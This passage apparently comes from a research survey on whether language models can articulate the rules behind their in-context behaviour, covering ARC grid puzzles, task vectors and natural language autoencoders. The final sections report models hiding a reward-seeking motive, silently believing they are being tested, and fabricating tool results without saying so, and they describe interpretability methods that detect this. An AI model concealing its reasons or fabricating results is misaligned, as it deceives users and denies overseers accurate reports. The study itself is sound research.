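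| Rule | Random order | Gemini-3.1-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part | 0.23 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Exception | 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.42 | 0.78 / 1.00 |
| Conditional | 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.64 |

On the conditional rule, the two models did little better than random order, so they probably had no rule to state. Gemini's result on the exception rule is harder to explain, because the model performed well above the baseline but never earned even partial credit for stating the rule. It may have copied the weapon from an account of a guardian with the same class or role, which often gives the right answer under that rule. Zheng and colleagues also suspect copying, and found that success on the conditional rule rose and fell with the chance that a weapon copied from the accounts would be right.

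Only seven people took part, and the models were not the strongest of 2026. A limit of 512 tokens also left the models little room to reason.

However, a gap remains in a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which *RuleForge* (2026) tested on rules shown in pictures. On one set of rules, it chose the right description 68.8% of the time but explained the rule correctly only 21.3% of the time. On a set of new combinations, the figures were 84.1% and 5.3%. Difficulty in reading the pictures can't explain the whole gap, because the model also had to read them to choose a description.

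Stating a rule and using it can also improve together. *ExplorationBench* (2026) had AI systems investigate artificial worlds and write reports on the rules they found. In one run, the system correctly stated 28 of 31 rules in its report after a round of exploration, and accuracy on new tasks rose from 11.0% to 81.9%. But in one world, systems still failed some tasks for which they had stated every necessary rule.

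### Rules learned in training

When the examples are in the prompt, a model can work out the rule again from them. The 2026 post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes experiments that removed that option by training the rule into the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The models learned to answer without written reasoning and were then asked to explain their answers and the rules.

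One task supplied two tables, one that turned Greek letters into numbers and one that turned numbers into colors. Given two letters, the model had to subtract the smaller number from the larger and look up the color of the result. The instructions never mentioned subtraction. The tables changed every time, so the model could not memorize the answers. Another task was a small board game in which a piece could capture only from certain "hot" squares.

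Both models learned the tasks but generally couldn't explain them correctly. One explanation of the board game involved a hot square between the two pieces, which is not a rule of the game. The models sometimes stated that they were sorting numbers in increasing order, but that is the first rule anyone would guess. In a version of the table task that used addition, a model often stated the rule correctly after training, but it had guessed addition about as often before training.

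Letting the models reason in writing while they learned the board game did not fix the problem. They learned to play well, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or unreadable, and gpt-oss-20b still answered that it didn't know the rules.

A reader objected that two small models without reasoning training might not be representative, and expected reasoning models to do much better. One of the experimenters replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and the reader withdrew that part of the objection. The objection that the models are small still applies. According to the post, the models also learned the tasks very narrowly, and long training on chess damaged their ability to say anything coherent about chess. Some failures may therefore be side effects of the training.

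### No access, or no single rule

A model that labels examples well but can't state the rule may be using a rule it has no way to report, or it may not be using any single rule.

The best evidence for a lack of access comes from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, such as a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, including noise and price, and the training data showed only which product to choose. The researchers then estimated the weights from the model's choices and asked the model to state them in a separate prompt.

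Early in training, the estimated weights correlated at 0.82 with the true weights but only 0.25 with the weights the model stated. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for the weights. The early model's choices already followed the formula fairly well, so the model was using a rule it could not yet report.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked inside 32 matched pairs of models that all followed their formula closely. In the models that reported accurately, the trained components that mattered most for choosing and for reporting were both concentrated around layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the components for reporting were still concentrated there, but those for choosing were concentrated around layer 49. Because a model runs its layers in order, the researchers suggest that the inaccurate models stored the preferences too late for the reporting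 process to use them. These preferences came from training, and the results might differ for a rule picked up from a prompt.

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that models often do a task without using a single rule. The researchers showed models five examples of a rule that changes lists of numbers, then asked for either the rule or the output for a new list. With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time and gave the right output 68% of the time. Claude 3.5 scored 44% and 79%. Both scores fell sharply when the researchers altered one example to break the rule, so the models weren't just guessing the outputs.

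Models did better when an example resembled the new list. Suppose the rule replaces the first two numbers with the sum of the last two, and the new list is 3, 4, 7. If an example turns 3, 3, 7 into 10, 10, 7, a model can adjust that answer slightly to reach 11, 11, 7. Li and colleagues found that examples helped in this way only when they were close to the new list. A model applying the full rule should depend much less on having a similar example.

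Testing inputs unlike any of the examples is therefore one way to separate the explanations. Another is to see whether an outsider can find a rule in the model's labels. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), one model labelled texts according to a prompt, and a second model tried to reconstruct the prompt from the labelled texts alone. The first model then labelled new texts using the reconstruction, and the researchers compared the two sets of labels. If an outsider can write a short rule that predicts a model's labels on new inputs, and the model itself can't, it is more likely that the model lacks access to its own rule.

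If the outsider fails too, the concept may be hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues found that models could transmit "joke ends with surprise" but had trouble with "comic voice". Their projections suggest that larger models will still struggle with concepts like "comic voice".

Measurements inside the network can also help. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) tested whether small models could identify the step that caused an AI agent to fail. With the best prompt, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model named the correct step 14.3% of the time, while a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity got 47.6%. The model therefore held information that was mostly missing from its answers. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. Evidence that a model lacks access to a rule it follows would also need to show that changing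 the internal information changes the model's labels.

Successful articulation needs a similar check. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes reports that a model bases on reading its own earlier output. A suitable check for ArticulateRules would use cases where a model's labels depart from the obvious rule. A model with access to its own rule should describe the departure, while one that works out the rule again from the examples should give the obvious rule.

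Someone who only wants to know what task a model performed doesn't need the model to introspect, since a rule worked out afterwards is just as useful if it matches the output. But if the model relied on similar examples, the faithful answer is that it had no general rule, and a test that requires a rule would count that answer as wrong.

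## Grid puzzles solved by an unintended rule

Models that labelled strings of words by a simple rule often could not state the rule they seemed to follow. On coloured-grid puzzles, newer models can usually state their rule, but it is often not the one the puzzle's author intended.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to one more grid. François Chollet introduced the format in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and meant the puzzles to require only basic ideas such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see the colours, but language models usually receive digits, so a row of red, blue, black and blue cells becomes 2 1 0 1.

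*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced an easier collection of puzzles covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids. The puzzles for a concept differ widely, so a shortcut is unlikely to solve most of them. With three attempts at each grid, people averaged over 90% on 11 of the concepts. GPT-4, the strongest language model at the time, scored below 30% on 15 of them.

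### Rating the rule as well as the grid

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (October 2025, later revised) gave the 480 tasks to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They prompted the models to give both the rule in words and the finished grid in one reply.

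When the grids were given as text and each model had one attempt, o3 completed 77.1% correctly at medium reasoning effort, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. In unpublished data from the 2023 study, people got 73.0% right on their first attempt. On accuracy alone, o3 did slightly better than people.

The researchers also sorted the stated rules by hand into three classes:

- **Correct-intended:** the rule fits the demonstrations and uses the idea the puzzle was built around.
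- **Correct-unintended:** the rule fits every demonstration but relies on something else.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

One person rated each rule and a second reviewed the rating. In a separate check on 192 rules, pairs of independent raters agreed 84.8% of the time. Some disagreement is hard to avoid because rules in ordinary language are often ambiguous or inconsistent. For this reason, *ARCANA* (2026), a later grid benchmark, tests a solver that writes its rules as code.

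Beger and colleagues rated o3's rules in every setting, but those of Gemini and Claude only where the models could also run Python code. The table shows the ratings of rules that came with a correct grid:

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, no code | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3, with code | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
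| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with code | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with code | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

With code, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or incorrect, compared with about 7% for people. The size of the gap is uncertain because almost a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to rate. If all of those had been unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%. People also saw colours while the models read digits, and nobody has tested whether people would find the same shortcuts in the digits.

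### Two puzzles

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top object and the bottom object and keep whatever lies between them. Claude stated this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by the digit that stood for the colour, and remove the first two. o3's was to remove every shape of the smallest size. These made-up grids, with three shapes each, show how such rules can agree at first and then give different results:

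| Grid | Top shape | Middle shape | Bottom shape | Intended rule removes | Gemini's rule removes | o3's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2 cells, colour 1 | 5 cells, colour 3 | 2 cells, colour 2 | Top and bottom | Top and bottom | Top and bottom |
| Demonstration 2 | 3 cells, colour 1 | 3 cells, colour 4 | 3 cells, colour 2 | Top and bottom | Top and bottom | All three |
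| Test | 4 cells, colour 1 | 2 cells, colour 3 | 3 cells, colour 2 | Top and bottom | Middle and bottom | Middle |

In the real puzzle, Gemini's rule also fitted every demonstration, but its answer for the test grid was wrong. The raters marked the rule correct-unintended. They marked o3's rule incorrect because it did not fit all the demonstrations.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of a row, which o3 stated. Claude's rule was to find the digits (which stand for colours) that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. For the row 3 5 8, each digit appears once and the second smallest is 5, which is also in the middle. For 5 3 8, Claude's rule would still give 5, although the middle digit is 3. Both rules gave the same answer on the actual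 test grid, so Claude's answer was correct. Gemini also answered correctly, with a very similar rule to Claude's.

Both unintended rules depend on the order of the digits. The digits were only supposed to name colours, but their order gave the model a cue that coloured squares don't have. To test how much such cues matter, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave the public ARC puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. The researchers suggest that training on such puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. The symbols may also be harder to work with, and the researchers describe the test as preliminary.

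Other unintended rules did not involve digits. In a puzzle about finding the bottom shape in a stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle that contains it). This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one. It gave the right answer for all three test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly visible and the top one were full of holes. In the text versions of such stack puzzles, 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended.

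### What the stated rule adds

A model's stated rule is useful evidence only if its grid follows that rule. Beger and colleagues checked by hand and found that the grids matched the stated rules in more than 90% of the cases they examined, for every model and for both text and images. For text with code, the rates were 98.1% for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude.

These rates partly reflect the format of the reply. The rule came before the grid, so a model could have built the grid to match the rule, as GPT-4 could when it stated its "wudsy" rule before labelling. A match also proves little when the intended and unintended rules produce the same grid. The wrong grids are more informative. o3 gave 61 wrong grids with a correct-unintended rule. Its grid and rule disagreed in at most 9 of the 480 tasks, so in most of those 61 cases it must have followed its stated rule correctly and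 gone wrong only in guessing the task.

The published percentages also make it possible to work out how often each kind of rule led to a correct grid:

| Model, text with code | Correct grids with an intended rule | Correct grids with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

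For o3 and Gemini, unintended rules gave the correct grid only slightly more than half the time, although they fitted every demonstration. Someone who saw only the output grids would have counted 76 of o3's misread puzzles as successes and could not have told the other 61 from errors of execution. The difference between the columns may be partly because models fall back on unintended rules when a puzzle is hard.

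A model may guess a different rule when it is given the same puzzle again. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids, and a model's rules received the same rating in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the grids. Inconsistent rating probably explains some of the variation. Overall accuracy and the share of each kind of rule stayed stable across runs, so these totals are more reliable than the result for any single grid.

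The prompt required models to give a rule, so the study measured whether they could state one, not whether they would volunteer it. The reply had a single field for the rule, and the researchers did not count how often a model mentioned that another rule would fit.

### Puzzles shown as images

When the models received the puzzles as images, accuracy collapsed. Without code, o3 completed 5.6% of the grids, Claude 5.2% and Gemini 4.2%. Code helped o3 considerably, probably because it could use image-processing software, and the other two only a little. But the models stated the intended rule much more often than they produced the right grid:

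| Model, with code | Text: intended rule | Text: correct grid | Images: intended rule | Images: correct grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.3% | 75.6% | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.0% | 60.4% | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.5% | 55.0% | 14.4% | 6.9% |

Gemini stated the intended rule for 113 of the image tasks but completed only 22 of those grids correctly. The models often got a grid's size wrong, put an object slightly out of place or gave a colour the wrong digit. The raters found these perception errors in 49% of o3's image tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

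Accuracy on text therefore overstated how well o3 and Gemini identified the intended task, and accuracy on images understated it for all three models. The remedy for a wrong grid would depend on the cause. A clearer statement of the task could help a model that sorted shapes by colour code, but it would do little for one that miscounted the rows.

### Testing one rule many times

Rating rules by hand is slow. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a November follow-up that shares two authors with Beger's study, used more test grids instead of asking for rules and rating them. The team wrote software that generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. A rule that works by coincidence on one grid is likely to fail on at least one of the other nine.

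Eight open reasoning models from the Gemma, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Phi families were each run three times. Average accuracy ranged from 4.0% for Qwen3-8B to 63.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%, so in 70% of the puzzles it got some grids right and others wrong.

Ambiguous puzzles are unlikely to explain much of this. A reviewer found 6.2% of the generated puzzles inconsistent or ambiguous, and the researchers corrected them. A second reviewer then judged 99.75% of the full set valid. However, the results don't distinguish misreading the rule from making mistakes while applying the right one. A model that had the intended rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would complete all ten grids correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

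Another experiment suggests that three demonstrations are often too few to identify the intended rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations alone. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when trained on three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58.3% when trained on 24. Because this network learned by changing its weights, a language model reading 24 demonstrations in a prompt might not improve as much.

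The follow-up's models also scored higher on the original ConceptARC, where Qwen3.5-27B reached 86.7%. Those puzzles have been public since 2023 and may be in the training data, which is another reason a high score doesn't prove that a model infers the intended rule.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked larger commercial models to use the rule behind each of 400 public ARC puzzles in five other ways. In separate conversations, a model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 84% to 89% of the ordinary test grids. For these three and the other two models tested, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points below its score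 on the ordinary grids. Some drop is inevitable, since five tests give more chances to fail than one.

Using separate conversations also tests faithfulness more strictly than asking for a rule and a grid in the same reply. The researchers took programs that worked on all of a puzzle's original grids and compared them with the same model's wrong answers from separate conversations. Only 21.1% of the wrong answers matched the output of the model's own program. They conclude that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. The low agreement is partly a result of the comparison itself, because a fully correct program would never match a wrong answer. The 21.1% that did match probably include many cases where the program follows a consistent but unintended rule that fits the original grids but differs from the benchmark's rule on new ones.

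### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

Beger and colleagues describe correct-unintended rules as a mismatch with the rules the designers intended, not as wrong. Stephen Downes, in an online comment on the research, complains that the puzzles expect a solver to discern the author's intent. The complaint is partly justified. As with the sequence 7, 11, 15, no finite set of demonstrations rules out every alternative, and when a model receives the grid as digits, their numerical order is as plain in the input as their position.

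Even people who study these puzzles can disagree about which grids a rule covers. Two programmers each wrote software to generate more examples of an ARC puzzle with three-by-three grids. One kept the grids at that size, while the other extended the rule to wider grids divided into three regions. Both versions fit the demonstrations, but *PotARCin* points out that a solver would have little reason to infer the extended one. Moskvichev and colleagues also acknowledge that a few ConceptARC test grids have more than one reasonable solution.

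It is also unclear how many wrong answers come from a rule that fits every demonstration the solver was shown. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the rules behind wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They had a language model edit a program for the intended rule until it reproduced the wrong grid, then ran the edited program on the demonstrations. Among the errors they could reconstruct, the edited program fitted all the demonstrations for 1.7% of human errors and for between 3.0% (GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort) and 6.7% (Qwen3.5-27B) of model errors. Rules that fitted only some of the demonstrations were much more common.

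Those figures are far below o3's, where 52% of wrong grids came with a correct-unintended rule. The models and puzzles were different, and the method reconstructed only about half of the errors. It also allowed changes to at most eight lines of the program, so it could miss rules very different from the intended one. LeGris and colleagues describe the rules that fit every demonstration as "arguably equally valid".

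Fitting the demonstrations doesn't ensure that a rule will work on new grids, though. Gemini's rule for the first puzzle would give different answers if the colours were assigned different digits, although nothing a person cares about would have changed. The rule also has a low prior probability in the hidden-task formula, since few people would design a puzzle around the order of colour codes. ARC is based on the assumption that a simple combination of basic ideas is a better description than a complicated one. Models that sorted reviews by sentiment when the author wanted them sorted by punctuation had the opposite problem, because the familiar rule was the unintended one.

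Whether an unintended rule does harm depends on the grids it is later applied to. Claude's rule for stacked shapes solved all three test grids, so it would not have harmed a user who had only those three. For the puzzle about top and bottom objects, one more demonstration with the smallest shape in the middle would have ruled out Gemini's rule. A puzzle author who sees only correct grids has no reason to add that demonstration, but one who also reads the phrase "sort these shapes first by their size" can see that it is missing.

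## Word pairs and the task name inside the network

Asking a model for its rule is one way to find out which task it has guessed. Another is to measure activity inside the network, which doesn't depend on the model's own account. Yang and colleagues did this to explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered "America" to this prompt:

```
Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:
```

The intended task is to name the producer, so the right answer for the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, is Dodge. North Korea makes the Hwasong-6 missile, so the second pair fits both "name the producer" and "name the country". The first pair fits only the producer task, because Apple isn't a country. An ideal guesser would therefore have answered Dodge unless it had strongly favoured the country task from the start.

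### Vectors that carry a task

Research from 2023 and 2024 found that a model can represent its task as a single pattern of internal activity, called a task vector or function vector. Researchers can extract this pattern from prompts with demonstrations and insert it while the model processes another prompt. The model then often performs the same task, even if the new prompt has no demonstrations.

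Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe how to extract a function vector. For the task of naming capitals, the steps are:

1. Run the model on lists such as "Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago; Egypt:" and record each attention head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the list no longer shows the task.
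3. Run the model on a shuffled list, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. If this raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15.
4. Add up the average outputs of the 20 heads with the highest scores. The sum is the function vector.

Davidson and colleagues adapted this method to written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Inserting the resulting vectors into prompts with neither instructions nor demonstrations raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the models mostly used different heads for instructions than for demonstrations. The two sets of 20 heads had seven in common in the 3-billion-weight Llama models and four in the 8-billion-weight ones. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average (20 × 20 / 1,024), so the mechanisms partly overlap.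 A monitor that recognises a task from its instruction vector might therefore miss the same task when demonstrations imply it.

A function vector is roughly a sum of contributions from the individual demonstrations. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated each contribution by letting the last token draw on only one demonstration and the query. In Gemma-2-2B, a weighted sum of these contributions pointed in almost the same direction as the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the directions are identical).

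They also built lists in which two-thirds of the demonstrations fitted more than one task. If the task is to write words in capitals, for example, "USA: USA" also fits copying, but "cat: CAT" doesn't. The heads that produce the function vector attended more to the unambiguous demonstrations. This difference was larger when the network could use earlier demonstrations to interpret later ones.

On that evidence, the Siri pair should have had more influence than the missile pair. Position may partly explain why it didn't. Wang and colleagues found that in lists without ambiguous demonstrations, attention mostly favoured the last demonstrations, and the missile pair comes just before the query. Swapping the two pairs would test this explanation. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the preference for clear demonstrations may not hold everywhere.

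### Heads that name the task

A function vector is a list of numbers and doesn't reveal which task it triggers until someone inserts it. Yang and colleagues looked for activity that people can read directly. A language model normally ends its processing by multiplying its internal state by a matrix that gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The researchers applied the same matrix to the output of single attention heads, a technique known as the logit lens, and read off the highest-scoring tokens. For some heads, these tokens described the task:

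| Prompt | Head | Among its highest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | Layer 16, head 25 | companies, firms |
| The antonym of push is | Layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |
| dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse: | Layer 13, head 22 | multiple, extended |

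Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. To qualify for a prompt, a head needs at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens to be on a list of words that the researchers chose for the task. To qualify for a style of prompt, it must qualify for at least 10% of the prompts in that style. These thresholds are low, and the choice of words is a matter of judgement. For example, the list for naming a musician's instrument includes "device" and "apparatus". As a check, the researchers had three language models write their own lists and found similar heads using them.

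The experiments covered 13 models and 17 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's currency. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, demonstrations and instructions shared 73% of a task's lexical heads on average. This is compatible with the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found among function-vector heads, which are largely a different set. Davidson's method selects heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang's selects them by the words they produce.

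A head could produce the word "cities" without influencing the answer, so Yang and colleagues tested for an influence by taking the heads' average outputs from ordinary prompts and inserting them into prompts that contained only a query, such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's normal performance, depending on the task. Outputs from prompts about a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads therefore help select the task, but for some tasks they account for only a small part of the performance.

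Other heads, which the researchers call retrieval heads, produce the answer. When the researchers strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and some prompts that had failed now succeeded. In one of these, the model had answered "The Blues Brothers" when the task was to name the Bluesmobile's producer, apparently because the signal for the company task was too weak to override a simple association between the car and the film. A wrong answer can therefore come from a weak task signal as well as from a competing task.

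### Two tasks in competition

"America" looks like a case of competition. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing the missile pair with control prompts that replaced it with a clear pair, such as "Gmail: Google". Both kinds had the same number of demonstrations and asked about the same products. The misleading prompts activated fewer heads for the producer task, and activated them less strongly. They also activated the heads for the country task more strongly.

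This fits the explanation that the country task diluted the signal for the producer task, although Yang and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. The analysis measured the country heads' activity without switching them off, so it doesn't show that "Dodge" would have returned without them.

The researchers found the same pattern in a task without any facts to recall. The model saw two pairs of numbers with one number chosen from each:

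```
[2, 5] → 2
[4, 3] → 4
```

In the ambiguous lines, the chosen numbers could be the even ones or the first ones. In the control prompts, the second line was [3, 4] → 4, so only the even-number rule fit. The model picked the even number 94% of the time with the control prompts and never with the ambiguous lines.

Yang and colleagues count the ambiguous prompts as failures, but "pick the first number" fits those prompts just as well as "pick the even number". The 0% is better read as a strong preference for one of the two rules. It also depends on using queries where the rules give different answers, such as [1, 6]. The sample ambiguous prompt in their paper ends with [6, 1], where both rules give 6, so the answer would not show which rule the model had guessed.

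The internal activity shifted here too, with fewer heads for the even-number task and more for the first-number task, but the words were less informative than for antonyms. The first-number heads produced "first" and "starting". The even-number heads produced "pair", "two" and "duo", which describe any list of two numbers, so a reader would have had trouble working out that the task was to choose the even number. The method depends on a task having a simple name, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract tasks may not produce readable words.

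### Mixtures of tasks

If a network represents several possible tasks at once, the strength of each could show how close a guess was. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied this in small networks that they trained from scratch. In one experiment, each training sequence recorded the rolls of one of several loaded dice, and the network had to infer which die it was to predict the next roll. For dice it knew from training, the network's internal state was approximately:

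$$h \approx \mu + \sum_t \beta_t\,\theta_t + \nu$$

Here μ is the average state, θ_t is the vector for task t, and ν depends on the latest token. The weights β_t sum to 1 and closely matched P(t | x), the probability of each task in the hidden-task formula. For the Nairobi prompt, such a network would add 0.8 times the country vector to 0.2 times the continent vector. When Yan and colleagues changed the weights by hand, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks, so the network was using the weights.

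Networks trained on enough different tasks could also learn tasks outside their training data from the prompt, using a part of their internal state nearly at right angles to the task vectors. Removing the task-vector part erased at least 84% of the benefit of context on the main training tasks but no more than 13% on new tasks. Removing the other part erased 85% to 100% of the benefit on new tasks and 2% to 4% on the main ones. This division resembles the one between recognition heads and learning heads that other researchers found with film reviews.

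Yan and colleagues found a similar layout in 12 pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In another test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements by one of three personas. The weight on the right persona rose from one third before any statements to 0.95 after 128. This evidence is observational, since they did not alter the weights in the pretrained models. The account failed in a small network trained on nested brackets, where a few recent tokens can't summarise what came before.

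Reading the network this way might reveal the 20% for "continent" that the answer "Kenya" doesn't show, much as output probabilities sometimes revealed a second continuation of a number sequence. It could also reveal a guess before it causes a wrong answer, even on an input such as "Perth:", where both tasks have the same answer. But someone has to supply the vectors for both tasks, and a person who has already thought of both could simply add "name the country" to the prompt.

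### Turning activity into text

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal state in words, without needing a list of candidate tasks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). It uses two language models. The verbalizer receives the studied model's internal state at one token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor estimates the state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that reduce the squared difference between the original state and the estimate.

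The resulting systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the internal states. This reward does not depend on whether the descriptions are true or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude.

One case comes close to a silent guess about a request. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and long before the model replied in Russian. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". According to the descriptions, the model suspected that the user's first language was Russian.

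In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept referring to the language of the eventual answer and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Those examples would have taught the model to answer in a language that the prompt doesn't use. They are better evidence than the descriptions alone because they don't depend on the verbalizer being right.

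In a second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions did mention it and suggested that the model was considering both odd and even answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into internal states, and added the difference to the model's own state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. However, the original behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

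The researchers also looked for signs that the model believed it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this belief in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The rate was 4% in real coding sessions. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate tended to fall. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, accepts that such checks reveal some internal state that tracks the difference between tests and real use. This does not establish that the descriptions explain that state correctly.

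None of these cases involves ambiguous demonstrations, so it is unknown whether a verbalizer would mention countries after the Nairobi prompt. Using a verbalizer would have one advantage over asking the model, because a verbalizer receives only the state at one token and can't work out the task afresh from the prompt. But a verbalizer is also a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things that the state doesn't contain.

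Such descriptions can also reveal information that a model fails to report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. They tried 32 wordings of this question and of similar ones about a blogger's age and a book's historical period. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own internal states than when it read the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so such descriptions have less to add.

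Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Other models did the same when a form required a value. Some descriptions of Qwen3-8B's state while it wrote these results included phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases would help warn someone reading a completed form, but the outcome varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of their method.

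### Invented details

The descriptions contain many invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. A language model judged that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about a real name, but gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

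A judge that saw only one of these descriptions could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. It could also predict fairly well whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, with F1 scores of 65% to 84%. This last test is the closest of these to testing disclosure because it covers requests for clarification, but it measures what the model is about to do rather than which task the model has guessed.

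More training may not remove the false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat, and Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded claims a judge could verify. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

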